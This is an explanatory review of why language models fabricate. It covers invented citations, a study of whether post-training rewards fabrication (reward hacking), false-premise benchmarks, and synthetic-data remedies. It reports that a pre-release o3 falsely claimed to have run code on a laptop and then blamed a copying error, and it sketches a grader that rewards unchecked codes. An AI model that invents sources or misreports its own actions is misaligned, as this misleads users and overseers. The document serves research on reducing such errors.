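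However, this isn't an entirely fair test of the human-text account. The three original base models mostly stopped citing when asked for citations, perhaps because a question followed by formatting instructions looks less like a scholarly article than an assignment sheet, which may continue with another question. A better test of genre would be to give a base model a page of an article ending with the heading "References" and check the entries it adds.

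### Longer answers and permission to be unsure

A model asked for citations might invent more of them just because it writes more, so the request for a long answer served as a control. Among the nine post-trained models, the estimated fabrication rate was 45.5 per cent with this request and 73.8 per cent with the request for citations, a difference of 28.4 points. Length therefore accounts for only part of the increase.

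Naboulsi also reports a more conservative difference of 12.6 points, which leaves out a correction included in the 28.4-point figure. Under the registered plan, a program looked up each reference in databases, and a language model with web search re-examined only the ones the databases hadn't confirmed. When Naboulsi checked 20 of the confirmed references by hand, 8 turned out to be invented. For the correction, the language model then re-examined 6,852 of the confirmed references and judged 1,836 to be invented.

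Some of the remaining effect comes from how responses were counted, because the request asked for at least two references and a single invented one made the whole response count as fabricated. When Naboulsi adjusted the fifteen-model analysis for the number of references, the odds ratio for the difference in how base and post-trained models responded to the request fell from 6.75 to 2.28, where 1 would mean no difference.

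The next table gives the raw fabrication rates for all twelve models together. Rates for the post-trained models alone would be higher, because the base models rarely cited anything.

| Works asked about | Question alone | Asked for citations | Asked for a long answer | Told uncertainty is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known | 16.2% | 44.9% | 13.8% | 11.4% |
| Obscure | 29.4% | 50.9% | 30.3% | 8.2% |
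| Nonexistent | 55.0% | 60.8% | 68.1% | 13.9% |

When the prompt contained only the question, fabrication rose as works became harder to recall, as the statistical account predicts. Adding a request for citations nearly tripled the fabrication rate for well-known works, where missing knowledge should matter least. This increase may be partly due to the requirement for two references, since a model that remembered the famous work still had to find another.

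Adding one sentence about uncertainty to the prompt cut the rate for nonexistent works from 55.0 to 13.9 per cent. As with GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, the instruction made the models guess less often without adding to their knowledge. They also cited less in general, with about 32 per cent of responses including a reference, compared with 68 per cent for the question alone.

Naboulsi also tested whether the internal activity of Tülu 3 8B shows that a reference is invented. A probe trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance on references (AUROC 0.43), but one trained on the model's own references scored 0.89 on references from other questions. A similar predictor based on a rough measure of each question's difficulty scored only 0.52. The model's activity therefore contains some information that separates real references from invented ones, although this doesn't prove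 that the model can use it to decide what to write.

### A targeted effect that didn't appear

The results didn't support Naboulsi's prediction that post-training would increase fabrication most for obscure works, where a real reference exists but the model probably can't recall it. With twelve models, each post-training stage multiplied the odds of fabrication by a factor 1.09 times as large for obscure works as for well-known ones (95 per cent confidence interval 0.98 to 1.21). With fifteen models, this ratio was 0.93, slightly in the opposite direction.

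The twelve-model study had a 73 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, so its null result was weak evidence that there is no effect. The fifteen-model study had an 83 per cent chance and is better evidence that fabrication rises broadly, but it isn't strong evidence against reward hacking. A model that can't recall a reference may have no information about whether one exists, and then it has no basis for treating obscure and nonexistent works differently, whatever its training rewarded.

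To test whether a careless evaluator would favour the models that fabricate more, Naboulsi trained a simple preference model on four surface features of responses: the number of references, how well they followed a standard format, how plausible their authors looked, and how plausible their journals or other venues looked. The preference model had no information about whether the references existed. After training on Tülu responses, it compared 3,600 pairs of OLMo responses and chose the final model's response over the base model's 86 per cent of the time.

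Nearly all of this preference came from the number of references. Among the 904 pairs in which both responses had the same number, the preference model chose the final version 52 per cent of the time, counting each of the 856 ties as half. The experiment therefore shows that an evaluator who counts references would reward the post-trained models, but it does not show that convincing details would fool an evaluator. No developer used this preference model in training, so the experiment shows only that such a reward is possible.

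### Problems with the measurements and the explanation

The absolute rates are uncertain. Naboulsi, the study's only author, was also the only person who labelled references by hand. In one check of 60 references that the grading model had labelled as invented, 12 were real. The grader also changed during the study. It labelled 37 per cent of the first 16,500 references as invented, 49 per cent of the next 7,500 and 50 per cent of the rest, although the mix of material hardly changed.

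If the grader became stricter over time about some prompts than others, it could create a false difference between them. Naboulsi had it grade 500 references again and found no sign of this, but the check included only about 60 references per prompt in each period and could have missed a modest bias. The difference between base and post-trained models is too large for these errors to explain easily. All the models had open weights and 8 to 72 billion parameters, so the rates may not apply to leading commercial assistants.

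A harder problem is that the results also fit plain instruction-following. Post-training teaches a model to follow instructions, so a model told to provide two citations may invent them if it can't recall any, even without a reward for appearing well sourced. The long-answer control doesn't rule this out. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, and that settling the question would require changing the reward during training. A researcher could train two copies of a model to follow instructions, rewarding one for every reference and the other only for references that exist. If the first copy invented many more references, the reward would be at least partly responsible.

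### Questions with false premises

Naboulsi's questions about nonexistent works rest on the false premise that the works exist. "Why did Einstein turn down the Nobel Prize?" also rests on a false premise, since he accepted it. In conversation, people mostly ask questions that they have reason to think have an answer, and a helpful listener assumes that they do. Written text reinforces this habit, because a question on a help page or in an exam is usually followed by an answer and seldom by a reply that the question makes no sense.

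As with the table in which some rows read "unknown", a well-fitted model that can't tell which premises are false will reject them only about as often as its sources do, but here people's habits set the rate. (A program could build the same habit into synthetic questions.)

A model may also answer a flawed question when it could have recognised the flaw. *BullshitBench v2*, a benchmark by Peter Gostev, tests for this with 100 nonsensical questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics. One of them, quoted by AI Productivity, asks how much of the variation in a company's quarterly earnings comes from the font weight of its invoices and how much from the colours of its financial dashboards. Recognising that this is absurd requires no obscure facts. Three language models grade each reply as a clear challenge, a partial challenge or an acceptance of the nonsense.

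According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every vendor accepted nonsense prompts at least half the time before the third quarter of 2025. Later that year, Claude Sonnet and then Claude Opus began challenging them more than 70 per cent of the time. Arena, a site that compares language models, says the Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models are far ahead of all others among more than 80 tested. In results added in May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 chat model clearly challenged 34 of 100 questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27. On an earlier set of 55 questions, it accepted 27, nearly half.

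These models presumably learned from much of the same public text in pretraining, so the gap between them probably comes mainly from later training. If so, developers can train models not to assume that every question has an answer. *Judge Before Answer* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. Models that process images as well as text struggled to recognise false premises, and training designed for the purpose improved them significantly.

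The benchmark scores may exaggerate the differences in what models can recognise. In *BullshitBench v2*, an independent critique based on 8,000 responses, Ashita Orbis argues that the benchmark measures style of reply as well as detection of nonsense, because it strongly favours a clear refusal to engage. A model that points out the problem and then tries to be useful gets only partial credit. The three graders also agree only about 80 per cent of the time. GPT-5.5's 39 partial challenges could therefore include many cases in which it noticed the problem.

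Challenging more questions isn't always an improvement. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that checking premises poorly makes models worse at answering questions in general. If few questions have false premises, a model that challenges even a small share of the sound questions can make more mistaken challenges than justified ones. A benchmark made up entirely of nonsense questions can't detect these mistakes.

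### Claims to have done something

People who write "I ran the program and got 42" have usually run the program. A model that learns from such reports can produce one without having run anything, much as the learner in the two-box game predicts a prize because the expert always found one. A claim to have run a program is easier to check than a reference, because the session log records which tools the model used.

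In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), the research group Transluce reports that an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 often claimed to have run Python code when it had no tool for doing so. In one conversation, it said it had run the code on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer. In another, it gave a large number that it claimed to have tested and found to be prime. When the user pointed out that the number was divisible by 3, the model attributed the mistake to a copying error. Transluce found this behaviour more often in OpenAI's reasoning models than in its GPT models, and suggested several possible causes. Some could affect any language model, such as ordinary hallucination and a tendency to agree with the user's assumption that it can run code. Others are more specific to reasoning models. Reinforcement learning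 that rewards only correct final answers doesn't reward a model for admitting that it can't solve a problem. A model trained with a code tool may also act as if it still has one when the tool is missing. The software also removes the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation, so the model no longer has that information when a user asks how it reached an answer.

The laptop must come from human writing, since the model has never owned one. But the missing reasoning would be a problem for any system that has to explain its past steps without a record of them. Without that reasoning, the model also resembles the patients in Coltheart and Turner's definition of confabulation, who don't know why they did something and give a reason anyway.

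## How far results from synthetic tasks carry over

A model trained on invented biographies can't claim to have run code on a laptop, but it can give a stranger a false birthplace, much as an assistant does. This resemblance may be superficial. A synthetic task can reproduce ordinary hallucination at four levels:

- behaviour, if the model makes the same kind of false statement in similar circumstances;
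- cause, if the same feature of the training or the prompt produces the statement, so that changing this feature changes the error rate in both models;
- mechanism, if the same process inside the network produces it;
- remedy, if a change that reduces the false statements in one model also reduces them in the other.

The same error can have different causes in different models. A model trained on a knowledge graph and an assistant may both state a false birthday for an unfamiliar person, but the first does so because every triplet in its training data ended in an object, while the assistant may do so because a scoring rule rewarded guessing.

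Models can also hallucinate for the same reason but through different mechanisms. The biography model that Zucchet and colleagues trained never had information about where people outside its training data came from. During its plateau it guessed cities according to their overall frequency, but later it favoured particular ones.

Even similar mechanisms can respond differently to the same change. For example, Ferrando and colleagues found unknown-name features, and strengthening them affected refusals less in some models than in others.

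Conversely, the same remedy can work on models that fabricate for different reasons. Letting a model look up birthdays in a database would reduce false dates whatever their cause.

### Tuning on a list of names

Jones, Palangi and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks*, tested whether a remedy carries over from a synthetic task. Their method, SynTra, gives a model a list of random names and asks, for example, for the first five people whose first name starts with E. Any name in the answer that isn't on the list counts as a hallucination, which a program can check instantly. The researchers had first tried asking models to reverse the words of a sentence or interleave two sentences. The models did badly, but those tasks were unsuitable because the errors didn't look like hallucinations.

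The researchers used two models with 13 billion parameters, Orca and Vicuna. Before tuning, both gave exactly the right answer less than 1 per cent of the time and kept to names on the list less than 17 per cent of the time. The researchers tuned each model in two ways. In one, they fine-tuned all its weights. In the other, they tuned only a string of numbers added to the end of the system message, the standing instructions that come before a user's prompt. In some versions they also trained the model to keep its original answers to 50,000 reading-comprehension prompts, so that it wouldn't pick up quirks of the names task.

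They then tested the models on three realistic tasks: answering search queries from retrieved passages, summarising meetings, and writing clinical reports from conversations between doctors and patients. GPT-4 graded the answers, and any answer with even one unsupported detail counted as a hallucination. The table shows the average hallucination rate over the three tasks.

| What the researchers tuned | Orca | Vicuna |
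|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.8% | 35.9% |
| System message, names task only | 23.6% | 48.3% |
| System message, names task and reading prompts | 18.3% | 33.4% |
| Whole model, names task only | 31.3% | 58.2% |
| Whole model, names task and reading prompts | 31.5% | 33.7% |

Tuning the system message with the reading prompts lowered both models' average hallucination rates. About four-fifths of Orca's improvement came from the clinical reports, where its rate fell from 47.0 to 28.6 per cent. Vicuna's rate on meeting summaries rose slightly, from 31.4 to 33.3 per cent, though that could be noise.

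Fine-tuning the whole model worked better on the names task than tuning the system message did, but it made Orca hallucinate more on the realistic tasks. A model can therefore do well on a synthetic task by learning something that hurts its performance on other tasks. For example, Jones and colleagues suggest that a model may learn to avoid line breaks because correct answers to the names task never contain them. On a real task, it might then write "The items are:" and stop instead of starting the list on a new line.

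Counting only false details can also mislead. Fine-tuning Vicuna on the names task alone removed about 85 per cent of the unsupported medical terms from its clinical reports, but also 99 per cent of the supported ones. Orca's best version lost 19 per cent of its unsupported terms and only 1 per cent of its supported ones, so it did not improve simply by saying less.

Jones and colleagues don't know which properties of the names task made the remedy carry over. The task differs from most confabulation because the right answer is in the prompt. They also relied on some real data, since they used search queries to choose their training settings. That can't easily explain the improvement in clinical reports, which they didn't use to choose the settings.

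### Fine-tuning on invented people

Invented data can also help when the model lacks the facts. Schulman argued that fine-tuning a model on answers it doesn't know teaches it to answer without knowledge. Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues (2024), in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, tried to prevent this by teaching the model the facts first. Their method, Prereq-Tune, has three steps:

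1. Train a small set of added weights on the facts that the fine-tuning examples require.
2. Freeze those weights and train a second set to do the task, such as writing biographies.
3. Remove the first set and keep the second.

During the second step, the model already knows every fact in the examples, so the training doesn't teach it to guess.

The researchers used GPT-4 to write biographies of invented people, with real Wikipedia biographies as a guide. They then made several versions of the facts that the model being trained would learn about each person. One version might include only Avery Linwood's birth year, and another only the birthplace. Each target biography contained only the facts in its version, so the second set of weights had to learn to write from whatever facts the model had learned.

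The researchers applied this to the base version of Llama 3 8B and asked for biographies of 183 real people.

| Training | Correct claims | Claims per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on real people | 32.7% | 20.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on invented people | 15.4% | 20.6 |
| Prereq-Tune on invented people | 45.3% | 16.0 |

Training on the same invented people therefore hurt or helped the model depending on whether it learned the facts about them first. Prereq-Tune produced shorter biographies than ordinary fine-tuning on real people did. They contained about as many correct claims, roughly 7 each, but about 9 false ones instead of 14. The use of GPT-4 doesn't explain the gain, because fine-tuning on GPT-4's paraphrases of the real biographies reached an accuracy of only about 35 per cent.

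Liu and colleagues also tested whether the model's answers depended on its stored facts. They trained two sets of knowledge weights that disagreed about the same invented people. In one set, for instance, Mira Telka was an astrophysicist, and in the other she was an architect. The model's answers matched whichever set was in place about 95 per cent of the time. Without either set, it did about as badly as a model that had never seen any invented data. Only the stored facts had changed, so they must have determined the answers.

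The method can also teach abstention. The model said "I don't know" to 85.6 per cent of the questions it couldn't answer, almost the same rate as a model trained on real examples. But it also abstained on about a third of the questions it could answer. In another version, the model learned from invented facts alone to begin uncertain answers with "I think it might be". This hedging carried over to real subjects, where the model's choice between stating, hedging and abstaining broadly followed how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page.

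Dang and colleagues checked their findings about invented people on a set of real questions and confirmed the main findings on models with up to 32 billion parameters. They caution that invented data may not capture the noise and complexity of natural text.

All these models had already learned from human text. Orca and Vicuna are fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 13B, and Dang and colleagues used pretrained Qwen models. The experiments show that synthetic data can change how such models use what they have learned, but not that a model trained without human text would fabricate for the same reasons or that the same training would reduce its fabrications.

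### How much human material remains

Models trained from scratch on synthetic data are better suited to that question, but the data can contain very different amounts of human material.

Symbolic triplets contain relatively little human writing, since people chose the facts and names but there are no sentences. Hron and colleagues hope that their models' hallucinations resemble ordinary ones because a knowledge graph mirrors how information is structured in the real world. However, adding more triplets increased errors, which is at least one difference from ordinary training.

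Biographies written from templates add English sentences, and Zucchet and colleagues cite earlier work indicating that small models trained on them store and use facts much as large language models do. In the research they summarise, a language model recalls a fact in three steps. An early attention layer combines the parts of a name, feed-forward layers look up stored information about that name, and a late attention layer selects the attribute the sentence requires. This evidence concerns how models recall facts, and a false answer about an unfamiliar person may arise differently. Zucchet and colleagues also only speculate that similar plateaus occur with natural text.

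Of the kinds of synthetic data, text written by another language model contains the most human material. *It's All Training* describes models trained from scratch on SYNTH, a collection of almost 80 billion tokens based on 58,698 Wikipedia articles. For the main part of the collection, one language model writes a question about a passage, and another writes the answer and the reasoning. People wrote the passages, and both models had learned from human text, so human conventions can enter at every step.

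The designers also had to add abstention, so a fifth of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge. Without these, every question would have a confident answer and the model would learn always to answer.

The reasoning in SYNTH includes symbols that mark claims as certain or uncertain. The largest model's factual score was 0.41 when its reasoning had more uncertain symbols than certain ones, and 0.50 when it had more certain ones. The smallest model, with 56 million parameters, made slightly fewer claims when uncertain symbols were more common, but it scored 0.17 in both cases, so its symbols did not predict when it was likely to be wrong.

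A 600-million-parameter model trained on SYNTH also tended to invent plausible but wrong meanings for telecommunications acronyms, much as the assistants did for PGGB. Further training on text generated from telecommunications articles and technical standards improved its handling of acronyms, which suggests that missing facts were part of the cause. But results from SYNTH can't establish whether a model would invent meanings without the influence of human writing, because SYNTH's text is derived from it.

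### A registry with a source field

An experimenter could study invented references without human text by building an imaginary registry. A program creates an archive of 10,000 documents and gives each a random six-digit code. It then creates registry entries, each with a serial number, a value, and a source field containing the code of the document the value came from. Some codes appear in thousands of entries and others in only one, and in some entries the source field reads "none on file".

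A model first learns to predict these entries. It then gets further training from a grader that gives one point for any code in the source field, without looking up the code, and zero for "none on file".

Suppose the model is asked about an entry it has never seen, and all 10,000 documents are equally likely to be the source. If the grader checked every answer and gave a point only for the right code, a guess among the real codes would earn 1/10,000 of a point on average. The careless grader gives the same guess a full point, which is 10,000 times as much.

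Occasional checks could remove this incentive. Suppose the grader looks up a share c of the codes, deducts L points for each invented one it finds, and gives one point for every code it doesn't check. Inventing a code then earns an average of

(1 − c) − c × L

This is below zero, the score for "none on file", when

c > 1 / (1 + L)

The grader has to check more than half of the codes when the penalty is 1 point, and more than a tenth when it is 9 points.

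The registry should reproduce several features of citation fabrication. The model would probably produce some well-formed codes that belong to no document, and make more mistakes about documents that rarely appear in its data. Training with the careless grader should make the model fill in the field more often without making the codes more reliable, as post-training seems to have done in two of the three model families Naboulsi studied.

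Naboulsi's study did not determine how much of the increase comes from careless grading. Training a second copy with a grader that looks up every code would show this.

The registry would lack most of what makes an invented reference convincing. A made-up journal article has a title that fits the question, an author who seems to work in the field, and a journal that readers respect. A six-digit code has none of these, although the program could make some codes depend on the subject. Every registry entry also has a source field, whereas readers expect references in a journal article but not in a text message. Nobody asks the registry model in ordinary English for at least two citations, a request that greatly increased fabrication in Naboulsi's post-trained models.

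### Which kinds of hallucination have carried over

In the table below, "shown" means an experiment with synthetic data matched a result from real questions or ordinary models. "Plausible" means there is indirect evidence or a good argument for a match. "Untested" means these experiments leave the question open, though others may have addressed it.

| Kind of hallucination | Behaviour | Cause | Mechanism | Remedy |
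|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess about a fact missing from the training data | Shown | Plausible | Untested | Shown |
| Wrong answer about a fact in the training data | Shown | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible |
| Error after fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts | Shown | Shown | Plausible | Shown |
| Detail that the prompt doesn't support | Shown | Untested | Plausible | Shown |
| Answer to an unanswerable question | Shown | Plausible | Untested | Plausible |
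| Imitative falsehood | Plausible | Plausible | Untested | Untested |
| Invented reference | Plausible | Plausible | Untested | Untested |
| False claim to have done something | Plausible | Plausible | Untested | Untested |

The evidence that synthetic results carry over is strongest for errors after fine-tuning. Gekhman and colleagues used real facts and Dang and colleagues used invented ones, and both found that learning unfamiliar facts can make a model less accurate about other facts. Training with Prereq-Tune only on invented people also reduced false claims about real people. But every result marked "shown" in the remedy column comes from models that had already learned from human text.

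Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with invented biographies suggest that varying how facts are worded in the training data could reduce false answers about them. *It's All Training* cites a 2024 study in which rewriting web text helped models memorise it better than word-for-word repetition did. This is consistent with the biography results, but better memorisation doesn't necessarily mean fewer false answers.

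The evidence on unanswerable questions is also indirect, because the models that Shi and colleagues trained on altered mathematics problems may have learned to decline every factual question.

Imitative falsehoods should be easy to reproduce in synthetic data, because a program could put a false value in most of the entries about some item. But a correction that works on a model trained on those entries might not work on a popular myth, because people repeat myths in many forms and often discuss them in order to reject them.

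No mechanism in the table is marked "shown", but one test looks fairly easy to run. Claude and Gemma both have features that respond to familiar or unfamiliar names. Researchers could look for such features in a small model trained only on invented biographies that include abstentions, then strengthen or suppress them to see whether the model guesses more or less often.

### AI systems without models of people

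These questions matter in practice because some safety proposals would keep most human material out of training. In 2019, the AI safety researchers Kumar and Garrabrant called for more work on advanced systems that don't model people, partly because a system that has learned what people approve of may produce designs that look good to its inspectors but aren't. A 2020 proposal called STEM AI would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Such a system could still fabricate, as AlphaFold 3 does when it predicts neat structures for disordered regions of proteins. SynTra and Prereq-Tune have been tested only on models that had learned from people, so developers would need to train models from scratch on tasks like the registry. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that some safety methods that rely on human feedback might also work with purely algorithmic feedback,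 such as the registry's grader. They also warn that even abstract puzzles reveal something about the people who designed them. The registry does this too, since the experimenter gave it a source field only because people cite their sources.
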